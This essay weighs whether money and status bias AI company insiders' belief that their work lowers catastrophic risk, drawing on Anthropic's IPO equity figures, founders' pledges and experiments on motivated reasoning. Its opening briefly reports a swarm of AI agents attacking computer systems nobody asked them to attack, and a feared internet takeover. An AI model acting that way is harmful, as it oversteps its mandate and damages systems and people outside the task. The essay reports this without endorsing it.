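# Whether money and status undermine AI insiders' judgment that their work reduces risk

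## What is the argument that insiders cannot judge their own work?

Frontier AI companies, of which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known, train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The people who run these companies say openly that the technology could cause a catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warned of loss of control over AI systems, their use for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He was writing after a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar flaws might take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that OpenAI's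 Sam Altman was also urging caution.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the critic Nate Soares, who posts as So8res (2026), gives the usual explanation company leaders offer for continuing to build AI, which is that they cannot stop its development but can pursue it more safely than their competitors. This explanation relies on what may be called the participation judgment, an insider's belief that their own work, or their company's existence, makes catastrophe less likely than it would otherwise be. An insider here is anyone who works for or leads a frontier company, or who left one recently and speaks from what they saw there. Critics reply that people whose income, shares and reputation depend on this belief are badly placed to judge whether it is true.

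### The insiders' own case

Amodei (2026) defends the judgment most fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He came to think that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI, so a careful company could make the total risk smaller than if it did not exist. He calls the mechanism the "race to the top", in which competitors copy the careful company. When Anthropic publishes a safety technique, other companies adopt it. When a responsible practice attracts good candidates to Anthropic, rivals copy the practice to compete for them. Amodei says he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in it.

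Amodei concedes that a company in the lead does more to raise its rivals' standards but also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension, but that its record still supports the strategy. In an October exchange with the critic Nathan Calvin, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei listed choices that had cost the company commercially, including support for the California AI safety law SB 53 and strict safeguards against biological misuse. Calvin's own list included $500 billion in computing deals and the end of Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk.

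Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) reaches a similar verdict with much less confidence. Carlsmith, a philosopher, had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and was about to join Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. He thinks the company is net positive in expectation because frontier companies can do some good things that others cannot do, or cannot do as well, and Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. These include running alignment research on the newest models, demonstrating alarming behaviour in them and setting norms for the industry. He judges that this outweighs Anthropic's marginal contribution to racing, faster timelines and risky deployment, and he feels worse about the AI landscape when he pictures it without Anthropic.

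Carlsmith states his doubts along with his verdict. He puts a double-digit probability on AI destroying humanity's future, and says Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important role in that. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that the only viable justification for trying is that somebody else may do it anyway. He warns that any comparison with a world without Anthropic has to include what its staff would be doing instead. He also says safety work could do good even inside an institution that does harm overall. So a person can believe their own work reduces risk while doubting that their employer does, and an objection to Anthropic's strategy does not by itself show that they are wrong about their own work.

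### What kind of fault the critics allege

The standard account of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. Dennis Thompson's *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) defines it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research (quoted in Spevick 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). The US Institute of Medicine defines it as circumstances that create a risk of such influence, and the government's Office of Research Integrity (ORI) repeats that definition.

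A conflict of interest is a risk that judgment will be biased, so a surgeon who owns shares in a company that makes artificial hips has one even if she picks the right hip for every patient. Saying that an AI company's employee has a conflict of interest therefore doesn't accuse them of bad faith, or even of error. Secondary interests are usually legitimate, and ORI counts social recognition among them as well as money. Rules focus on money mostly because it is easier to measure than prestige.

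For an AI insider, the primary interest is the public's safety from catastrophe. The secondary interests are pay, equity (shares or options in the employer), standing among colleagues and, less obviously, a good conscience. Zarkesh (2026), who wrote *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* three months after leaving Anthropic, says it is "extraordinarily uncomfortable" for people whose identity rests on altruism to consider that their work may do harm. An insider who gave away all their equity could still have this interest in a good conscience.

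Critics often run together three charges that call for different evidence:

- lying for gain, where an insider privately thinks the company makes the world more dangerous and tells the public otherwise;
- acting against one's own belief for gain, where an insider thinks the work ought to stop and carries on because it pays;
- sincerely believing what pays.

The argument about insiders' judgment concerns their sincere beliefs. Soares's complaint is mainly about conduct, since he says that Anthropic does not behave sensibly given its own leaders' worldview. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) makes both complaints. He grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says, but criticises his conduct, remarking that Amodei is not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. On belief, Karpf holds that good intentions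 like Amodei's warp in predictable ways, and that Amodei's proposals for regulating the industry all happen to benefit Anthropic. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) goes further and treats sincerity as part of the problem, arguing that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favour its business aggressively.

A leaked memo can show that someone lied, and comparing people's conduct with their words can reveal hypocrisy. Neither test works on someone whose words, conduct and private thoughts agree because the same incentive has shaped all three.

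### The different accusation that companies exaggerate the danger

A more popular complaint is the opposite one, that AI companies talk up the danger of their products because it is good for business. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, describes human extinction by AI as a story the industry itself has imposed. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, sorts such theories by alleged motive: to make the product sound powerful, to distract from present harms, or to win regulation that shuts out smaller rivals.

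Alexander rejects all of them, and on the main point his evidence is good. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. He also shows that Amodei was discussing the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Insiders' belief in the risk probably did not come from the money, since it predates the money and people without the money share it.

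None of this supports insiders' judgment that their own work reduces the danger. The surveyed researchers gave their view of the danger, and they could hold that view and still think that Anthropic makes it worse. By Alexander's account, the remedy that Amodei favoured in 2017 was to get AI developers to cooperate. Someone can be right about the danger for decades and later adopt a convenient view of their own part in it. If anything, Alexander's success makes a mistake more serious, because a self-serving error about a real catastrophe is worse than one about an imaginary one.

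### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the critics' reasoning has five premises.

1. Insiders have a great deal to gain from believing that their work lowers the risk, and a great deal to lose if they stop believing it.
2. Stakes of this kind distort sincere belief.
3. The participation judgment is especially exposed to distortion, because the evidence for it is ambiguous and events seldom correct it.
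4. Insiders cannot find and remove the distortion by examining their own thinking.
5. Other people, with less at stake, are able to judge the same question.

Critics conclude from the first four that listeners should discount insiders' judgment, which means giving it less weight as evidence without treating it as false. Some critics use all five to conclude, more strongly, that insiders should defer by adopting the verdict of people with less at stake in place of their own.

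Money gives AI insiders an indirect reason to believe that their work reduces risk. Anthropic's shares rise with its commercial prospects, not because it makes the world safer. But the belief allows an employee who fears a catastrophe to stay, and staying brings a salary, equity that can be worth millions of dollars, and the respect of colleagues. An engineer who has never worried about AI risk doesn't need the belief. The argument therefore applies most strongly to the people who take the danger most seriously.

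Psychologists call the supposed distortion motivated reasoning, which means reaching a sincere belief partly because one wants it to be true, through biased search, weighing or recall of evidence. Experiments are needed to test whether having money or status at stake reliably produces it, and insiders' own recollections are suggestive at most. Ivan Vendrov (2026), in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, remembers a paralysing "fear-greed complex" at Anthropic three years earlier, but fear and greed can paralyse people without leading them to believe anything false.

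The claim about exposure is better supported, and much of the argument depends on it. An engineer who predicts that a change will speed up training learns within days whether it did, but nobody can observe a world without Anthropic to check whether the company reduced risk. The facts people can observe do little to settle the question. Amodei thinks the company's record vindicates its strategy. Zarkesh considers much the same record and credits Anthropic for its safety research, its political work and its decision to admit outside evaluators, but finds the net impact hard to justify because the company also pushed the frontier forward and put pressure on its rivals. They disagree about how to weigh these items, and a preference can influence that weighing without anyone misstating a fact.

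The "race to the top" theory makes this worse in one respect. If leading the field makes a company's good example more influential, then nearly every commercial success also counts as a gain for safety, and people who hold the theory will seldom conclude that they should do something unprofitable. This doesn't show that the theory is wrong, and outsiders could check its claim that rivals copy safety practices to compete for staff. So far, the main evidence for that claim in Amodei's essay is his own report of what happens when he recruits.

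Zarkesh also identifies where bias is likely to enter. Much of the case for pushing ahead rests on distrust of whoever would otherwise lead, so the better insiders think of their competitors, the harder it is to defend their own acceleration. An insider who thinks slightly too badly of OpenAI could therefore reach a biased conclusion even while weighing the risks and benefits honestly.

Zarkesh reports already doubting the company's impact before leaving, but not seeing the full extent of "my own motivated reasoning" until afterward. The critics would predict this, but the account is one person's memory and relies on introspection, the faculty whose reliability is in question. Someone who has left also has a reason to believe that leaving was right. The safer point is that an employee who never notices their shares influencing a decision has not shown that the shares had no effect.

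### What a motive can and cannot show

Rejecting a claim because of its source is called the genetic fallacy. A tobacco company's statistician who says that a rival's cigarettes cause cancer has an obvious motive, but the claim is still true. Even a complete explanation of why Amodei would like to believe that Anthropic lowers the risk would not show whether it does. Showing that Anthropic raises the risk requires arguments about racing, safety research and what rivals would have done without it.

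A motive matters when a listener is relying on somebody's word. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a company lowers the risk. If a disinterested expert would believe that it does in 80% of cases where this is true and 20% of cases where it is false, then by Bayes' rule the expert's "yes" should raise the listener's estimate to 80%. If an expert with a stake in the answer would believe it in 95% of cases where it is true and 80% of cases where it is false, that expert's "yes" should raise the estimate only to about 54%.

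The figures are invented, but they show that heavily discounting what insiders say is no reason to believe the opposite. As the two rates approach each other, the expert's word loses its value as evidence, and the listener's estimate falls back toward 50% but not below it. A "no" from the interested expert still lowers the estimate to 20%, the same as a "no" from the disinterested one, because the stake makes true and false "no"s rarer in the same proportion.

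Karpf (2026) writes in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that insiders who warn of doom do believe what they say, but that their belief gives the rest of us no reason to share it. That is too strong as a rule for all testimony, since even a biased expert's word can be some evidence. It also doesn't address the insiders' arguments. We can check Amodei's claim about recruits with the companies that lost them. Carlsmith's sense that a world without Anthropic would be worse is much harder to check, so accepting it depends more on trusting his judgment, and his circumstances matter to whether we should.

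Deferring to people with less at stake requires much more than discounting one's own judgment. Such people must exist, know enough about the matter and have reached a view, and the insider must be able to identify them without just picking those who agree with the insider. An insider who defers also sets aside what they have learned on the job, including things they aren't allowed to share. They could instead keep the same belief but hold it less firmly.

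Carlsmith chose a position of this sort. He published his statement between leaving one employer and starting with the next. By then he had spent years writing down his views on AI risk, but he had already accepted the new job. He said the company's intellectual climate, his salary and his equity might distort his judgment, and he planned to stay in touch with people who see AI differently. But he declined to rule out learning things at Anthropic that would bring him closer to his colleagues' views, because he saw no strong enough reason to mistrust his future conclusions in advance. That is reasonable, since people do learn things at work, but it means he will be judging whether a later change of mind was learning or distortion while holding the job.

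## How much do lab employees and leaders stand to gain?

The critics' first premise, that insiders have a great deal to gain from believing their work lowers the risk, is the easiest of the five to check. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. At the price set the evening before, its employees' stakes averaged about $44 million, and each of its seven founders had a stake worth about $19.9 billion.

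People have a financial reason to hold a belief only if they would lose money by giving it up. An Anthropic engineer who changed their mind about the company would keep much of their wealth. Which part they would lose depends on the terms on which AI companies grant shares.

### How equity pay works

On top of a salary, AI companies usually promise new staff a certain number of shares or options, called a grant. A restricted stock unit (RSU) turns into a share when it vests, meaning when it becomes the employee's own. An option is the right to buy a share at a price fixed at the time of the grant, so its holder profits only from any rise in the share price since then. Grants commonly vest in installments over four years, and an employee who leaves early loses whatever has not yet vested.

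Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, so some companies arrange tender offers, in which the company or outside investors buy shares from staff at a set price. Once a company lists on an exchange, anyone can buy its shares, but insiders usually agree to a lock-up, a period in which they can sell only some of their shares or none.

An employee's incentives change as equity moves through these stages. Unvested equity gives them a reason to stay. Employees keep vested shares under lock-up if they resign, but those shares give them a reason to want a high price when the lock-up ends. Cash from shares already sold doesn't depend on staying or on the share price. Two engineers who are each "worth $40 million" can therefore have very different incentives if one has sold all their shares and the other has sold none.

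Options also expose their holders more to changes in the share price than RSUs do. If a share falls 2%, from $83 to $81.34, an RSU also loses 2% of its value, but the gain from immediately exercising an option to buy at $60 falls 7%, from $23 to $21.34. A recent hire with options like these has less money at stake than an early hire, but a larger fraction of it depends on the next few months.

### What Anthropic's people hold

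Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, reported that some 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. That total probably excludes the founders' $139 billion. If it included their shares, the average for everyone else would be only about $17.5 million. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), which draws on the final prospectus, reports that employees, consultants and other insiders could sell up to 315 million shares, a tenth of their locked-up holding, from the first trade. That implies a holding of about 3.15 billion shares, worth $261 billion at $83, with the founders' shares under separate terms.

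The $44 million is a mean, and some very large holdings raise it. CNBC, which Fore cites, reported that at least 400 early hires would have $100 million or more. If those 400 averaged $300 million each, they would hold $120 billion in total, and the other 4,900 employees would average $23 million. The median could be lower still. It is at least $1 million if Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Turns Over 5,000 Employees Into Millionaires* (2026) is right that the listing made about 5,100 employees millionaires.

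The price has swung widely since. The first public trade was at $111.50. Five days later the shares fell below $83 for the first time (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, 2026), and that week's low was $73.85 (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). On 3 December they reached an intraday record of $123.18 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026). The mean holding was worth about $39 million at the low and $65 million at the high.

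Employees could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day, and can sell another 35% once Anthropic has reported its 2026 results. The founders each sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering, for about $280 million, and may sell 29% of their shares about 180 days after the debut. Until those dates, the share price will depend partly on how quickly Anthropic releases new models, so staff who are asked whether a release should wait have a financial stake in the answer.

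Anthropic's leaders seem to regard the money as a problem. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) cites Axios reporting that interviewers now ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, that they had answered honestly that they would not be happy. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried about keeping employees who are committed to the mission. The interview question is a weak filter, since candidates can guess which answer the company wants and some spend more than $4,000 on coaching, but asking it suggests that the company does not think its staff are immune to the money.

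### OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind

OpenAI is not publicly traded, but its employees have sold billions of dollars of shares in tender offers. *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (36氪, 2026) reports that about 600 employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. Around 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the other 525 received about $8.3 million on average. Only people who had held their shares for two years could take part. In August 2026, OpenAI bought back about $7 billion more from its employees at a price that valued the company at $852 billion (Rahmoune, *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés*, 2026).

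The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. This isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's $44 million, which covers everything staff had accumulated over several years, valued at a price few could have counted on when they joined.

Some insiders prefer not to reduce their stake in the company when a tender offer lets them sell. In Anthropic's staff sale earlier in 2026, employees sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion of shares that investors had reportedly been willing to buy. One possible reason, according to *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 金融界, is that some employees expected a better price after the listing. Anyone who held out for that reason kept more of their wealth in the company whose effects on the world they were judging.

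Meta has competed by making huge offers to a few people. 36Kr describes packages of more than $100 million, and the New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years. Well-known researchers can judge from such offers what their own skills might earn, though the offers are little guide to ordinary pay at Meta.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and pays its staff partly in publicly traded Alphabet shares, whose price also depends on search advertising and cloud computing. A DeepMind researcher's shares would lose relatively little value if DeepMind held back a model, and the researcher can sell them once they vest. Many of Anthropic's staff have most of their wealth in a single AI company. If equity distorts judgment, it should distort the judgment of Anthropic's staff more. Comparing what the two groups believe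 about their own employers would be a fair test of the critics' claim.

### What a safety delay would cost

Suppose Anthropic's safety researchers ask the company to hold back a model for three months, and investors respond by cutting its valuation by 2%, or about $30 billion. Employees lose about $0.9 million each on average, which is more than two years' base salary for a staff software engineer ($320,000 to $405,000, according to Fore). A founder loses about $400 million, or about $80 million if they have given away 80% of their shares.

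These are the losses if the delay happens. Someone deciding whether to argue for the delay should multiply them by the chance that their argument changes the outcome. The chances in this table are invented, and the stakes are calculated at $83 a share.

| Holder | Stake | Loss from a 2% fall | Chance of deciding the matter | Expected cost of arguing for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee with no say over launches | $44 million | $0.9 million | 1 in 1,000 | about $900 |
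| Researcher whose test results can stop a launch | $44 million | $0.9 million | 1 in 5 | about $175,000 |
| Founder | $19.9 billion | $400 million | 1 in 2 | about $200 million |
| Founder, counting only the fifth they keep | $4 billion | $80 million | 1 in 2 | about $40 million |

For most employees, then, the share price is a poor reason to oppose a delay. They would also hardly notice a delay's effect on the price, since the shares rose 15.9% on 30 November alone. Someone who thinks a rushed launch could end in disaster might even expect a delay to raise the price in the long run. The incentive matters for people whose decisions can move the price. The founders are the clearest case, since together they control 50.1% of the shareholder votes (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*).

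Vesting works differently, because an employee can lose unvested equity just by resigning, whatever happens to the share price. An engineer with $44 million in equity, a quarter of it unvested, would give up $11 million by leaving. For ordinary staff, the money therefore affects the participation judgment, which lets a worried engineer stay, much more than the judgment about whether to delay a particular model. Some people have given up equity anyway.

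Dollar figures also exaggerate how much the founders personally need a higher share price. A founder with $280 million in cash will live no differently if the remaining $19.9 billion becomes $19.5 billion. An engineer who has never sold a share and plans to buy a house when the lock-up ends may well mind a $0.9 million loss more than the founder minds a $400 million loss. If founders still badly want the price to rise, they probably have reasons other than personal spending.

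### Shares promised to charity

All seven founders have pledged 80% of their Anthropic equity to philanthropy. Before the listing, Sataua estimated that the pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion at the last private share price (*Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, 2026). The Associated Press estimated its value at $112 billion at the $83 offer price (cited in Faisal, *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*, 2026). Anthropic's registration statement describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not yet settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

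Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that Dario Amodei has already put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds. These are charitable accounts whose donors give up ownership of the money but still recommend who should receive it. Amodei still votes the donated shares, which are about 2% of the total listed under his name.

Employees can give too, and Anthropic matches their donations at up to three to one, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). At the top rate, when an employee donates 100 shares, charity receives the value of 400. The company has also placed 846.8 million shares, about 5% of its stock, in its own Public Benefit Fund. Canelakes points out that the value of all this giving depends on the share price.

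A pledge therefore removes less of the conflict of interest than it first appears to. The $80 million in the table counts only the shares a founder keeps, but people pledge money to causes they care about. A founder who values a dollar given to malaria prevention as highly as a dollar of their own still loses the equivalent of $400 million when the company's value falls 2%. Matching can make the stake larger. In a 2% fall, the employee with 100 shares would have lost the value of two shares before donating, whereas the causes they chose would lose the value of eight afterwards.

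Money for charity may be the more persuasive motive, too. A person can suspect themselves of greed when a convenient belief would make them rich, but a belief that would fund vaccines or AI safety research feels like a matter of duty. A rich person's own spending soon stops adding much to their life, whereas a donor can go on finding good uses for another billion dollars. (Safety organisations that hope to receive the donations acquire a stake of their own.)

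The pledges are still decent evidence that the founders are not simply greedy. Someone who wanted the money only for themselves would have little reason to publicly promise most of it away, even revocably, and would hurt their reputation by breaking the promise. But the pledges are much weaker evidence that the founders can judge Anthropic as if they owned none of it.

### Status as a stake

Besides money, insiders could lose status, access and influence. A job at a frontier company brings the respect of other engineers and access to unreleased models. The company's leaders also get a hearing from governments. Amodei, for example, attended a White House meeting about AI between officials and technology executives on 29 September 2026. Many insiders also believe they are living through one of the most important events in history, and the job puts them among the few thousand people shaping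 it.

Most of these non-financial benefits end when an employee leaves. A former employee keeps their vested shares but loses access to unreleased models and internal discussions, and the chance to influence the next decision. Insiders can reduce their financial stake by selling some of their shares in a tender offer or pledging most of them to charity, but they have no similar way to reduce their stake in prestige and the other benefits.

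Status is also tied more closely than equity to the judgment that working at the company reduces risk. If the company in fact raises the risk of catastrophe, an engineer's shares may keep their value, but the engineer has reason to regret a career they were proud of. People without shares have this stake too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no equity in the company, so a rule based only on shareholdings would have given little reason for concern about him.

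Status can also push people toward the opposite belief. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Parts of that community have turned against the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. An employee whose oldest friends think this loses standing with them by staying. Leaving can bring recognition. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September over safety, made headlines around the world, and on the day of the listing he addressed protesters outside the company's San Francisco headquarters.

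Which way status pulls an employee's judgment depends on whose respect they want. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and a newcomer who was never part of the safety community may care little about its opinion of them. The respect of their colleagues, who have all decided to stay, matters every working day.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

Evidence of what insiders privately want is rare, but a lawsuit has made some public. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, later sued it, alleging that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. The court records in *Musk v. OpenAI* include emails and private notes from 2017, when the founders were arguing about whether to create a for-profit company and who would control it.

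Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, asked himself in his notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He was then considering whether he wanted Elon Musk to lead the company. Elsewhere in the notes he wrote that it would be wrong to take the non-profit away from Musk. OpenAI responded in a January 2026 post, *The truth Elon left out*, that Musk's side had quoted the notes selectively. According to OpenAI, Musk had agreed that it needed a for-profit arm, and the talks failed because he insisted on control.

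The emails are more about rank than money. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He feared that the proposed structure could give Musk absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. He told Altman that he and Brockman did not understand why Altman cared so much about being chief executive, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

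Brockman's question shows that he was thinking about personal wealth while deciding how to organise a project that he thought could affect everybody. It doesn't show that the money changed his view of the risks, and Musk's lawyers had an incentive to pick the least flattering lines. Sutskever's email was not written for a court, and in one way it is more discouraging. He and Brockman had worked with Altman and heard his reasons for wanting the job but still could not tell what motivated him, so people who know Altman only from interviews are unlikely to do better.

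## Does having something to gain change what people sincerely believe?

Neither private notes like Brockman's nor surveys of AI company staff could establish whether money changes what insiders believe. If Anthropic's employees think better of the company than outsiders do, owning shares may have improved their opinion of it, or the company may attract people who already admired it. Studies of lawyers have the same problem. Practising lawyers' predictions favour their own side, but as Spamann (2024) notes, lawyers also choose which side to work for.

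Experimenters get around this by assigning people to a side at random. If the two sides then believe different things, the assignment must have caused the difference.

### How a wish becomes a belief

People can't usually decide to believe something because they would gain from it. They need reasons, but wanting to believe it can affect which reasons they end up with. For example, an engineer at Anthropic might want to conclude that her company makes a catastrophe less likely.

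She has one free evening to read about the question, and she picks a colleague's essay over a critic's. When she does meet unwelcome evidence, she holds it to a higher standard. Moore and Loewenstein (2004), in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, use the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's description of this: people ask "Can I believe it?" of a claim they like and "Must I believe it?" of one they don't. She accepts a report that a rival copied Anthropic's safety testing because it is believable. She doesn't accept a report that Anthropic's latest model made a rival hurry, because the rival might have hurried anyway. That objection is fair, but she doesn't think to apply it to the first report, where the rival might have started safety testing anyway.

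When an employee of an AI company explains to friends and job candidates why she works there, she rehearses her arguments, and they come to mind more easily the next time she considers whether her work reduces risk. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, add that people who have taken a position in public feel pressure to believe it, because otherwise they would have to think of themselves as hypocrites.

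Finally, having something to gain can change what people remember. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) found in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* that negotiators remembered more of the facts that favoured their own side. In 2019, David Huffman and colleagues found something similar in real workplaces, where managers misremembered feedback on their past performance in ways that kept them overconfident.

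The engineer has not lied to anyone. Careful reasoning won't correct her judgment, because she can't weigh arguments she never read or no longer remembers.

Moore and Loewenstein's theory of why she wouldn't notice is that self-interest works automatically, much as eyesight does, while a sense of professional duty takes deliberate thought. People can partly observe their deliberate thinking but have little access to automatic processes. Some of the evidence is rather distant from the engineer's case. In one study, people memorising a seven-digit number were more likely to choose cake over fruit salad than people memorising two digits. That shows impulse overriding deliberation within a few seconds, whereas the engineer forms her view over months.

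### Agents for buyers and sellers

Moore and colleagues tested whether people can drop a partisan view when they have good reason to. They divided 112 people into groups of four, each made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. Everyone in a group read the same information about a company called E-Settle. The agents advised their clients on its value, and the clients then negotiated a price.

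The agents also wrote reports that only the experimenter would see, in which they were told to estimate the company's value as impartially as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of that figure. An agent who had knowingly exaggerated for a client could now give an honest number and collect the money. But the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

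The experimenters also varied how they paid the agents. One group received a flat $9, another received $3 plus 50 cents for every million dollars the price moved in their client's favour, and a third received $3 plus whatever the client chose to give them afterward, up to $10. If money caused the bias, the agents on a flat fee should have been less biased, but the pay scheme made no significant difference. In a follow-up experiment, every agent received the flat fee, so none could earn more by favouring a client. The sellers' agents still valued the company at $16.5 million and the buyers' agents at $11.3 million.

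This experiment only partly supports critics of AI insiders, because it is good evidence that working for somebody changes what people sincerely believe but poor evidence that money does. It could have missed a moderate effect of pay, since it had only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay scheme, and 50 cents per million dollars is a small incentive. But if the result carries over to AI companies, an Anthropic engineer who gave up all her shares would keep much of her bias, because she would still work for Anthropic.

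Professionals show the effect too, though less strongly. Moore and colleagues gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Auditors who imagined that the company under audit had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The auditors' own valuations leaned the same way, but the difference was not statistically significant. The auditors had unusual reasons to be careful, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

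The closest parallel to a safety evaluator on an AI company's payroll may be the expert witness. *More Than a Feelin'* (Knutson et al., 2015) reports that psychologists who believed the prosecution had hired them gave defendants higher risk scores than those who believed the defence had, although both groups saw the same case facts. People favour an assigned side even when they can't affect the outcome. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2012) describes a study in which Dan Simon and colleagues told participants that a judge had already decided the case, then asked for their own verdicts. Participants still leaned toward their assigned side.

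### Learning one's side before or after reading the case

An older experiment offers evidence of when the bias arises. Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, had pairs of people negotiate over a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist demanded $100,000 from a driver. According to lecture notes by the economist David Autor, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), both people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas. They guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same material, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000.

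They then had 30 minutes to settle. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 to them, and every five minutes without a deal cost both sides $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's actual award of $30,560 applied.

Half the pairs learned who was the motorcyclist and who was the driver before reading the testimony, and the rest learned only after they had read everything and made their guesses. Both groups then bargained over the same facts with the same incentives. Of the pairs who knew their sides from the start, 72% settled, compared with 94% of those who found out later. This is probably because it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to distort an honest estimate after making it.

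This suggests that AI insiders have some protection from bias if they formed their views before they had a stake, as Carlsmith largely did on the size of the risk. Their views of the company's record can't be protected in the same way, because by the time Anthropic had a record to judge, its staff already had a stake in the company.

The size of the effect is in doubt, however. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Again fewer pairs settled when they knew their sides first, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect over the original finding. Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless call their replication successful, partly because people's lopsided weighing of the legal arguments fully accounted for the drop in settlements. That seems generous, since there may have been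 no real drop to explain. The original gap of 22 percentage points is probably too high.

A later experiment with the same lawsuit gives better support for the idea that people overlook unwelcome evidence. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 98 business students learn their sides, read the case and make their predictions. Half of them had to list the weaknesses in their own case before predicting. The average gap between the motorcyclist's and the driver's predictions was about $21,800 among students who made no list and $4,700 among those who did. Without the list, 65% of pairs settled, compared with 96% with it. So the students could see the weaknesses in their own case, but most of them didn't look for them unless asked.

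### Debaters who have to argue a side

Experiments in which students act out lawsuits for a few dollars are weak evidence of how experienced adults think. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. These debaters argue often and care about doing it well. The tournaments randomly assign them to support or oppose a motion, such as one regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, and give them 15 minutes to prepare without looking anything up.

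Just before the speeches began, the researchers asked the debaters how likely it was that relevant factual statements were true. One statement was that more than 35% of Britons in a 2018 poll thought Europe's passport-free zone had more disadvantages than advantages for the United Kingdom. The debaters also estimated the chance that their side would do better in most of the other rooms, where different people were debating the same motion. They could win money for accurate answers to both questions. Finally, they divided money between two charities, one of them connected with the motion.

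Debaters were more likely to believe a fact if it helped their side, and more confident that their side had the stronger case. Each gap between the sides was about a quarter of a standard deviation. If you picked one debater at random from each side, the one supporting the motion would have the more favourable view of it about 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected without bias. The charity question showed only weak signs of an effect. Overall, the effects were about 21% as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that those studies may have used more divisive topics, or that journals may have preferred to publish striking results.

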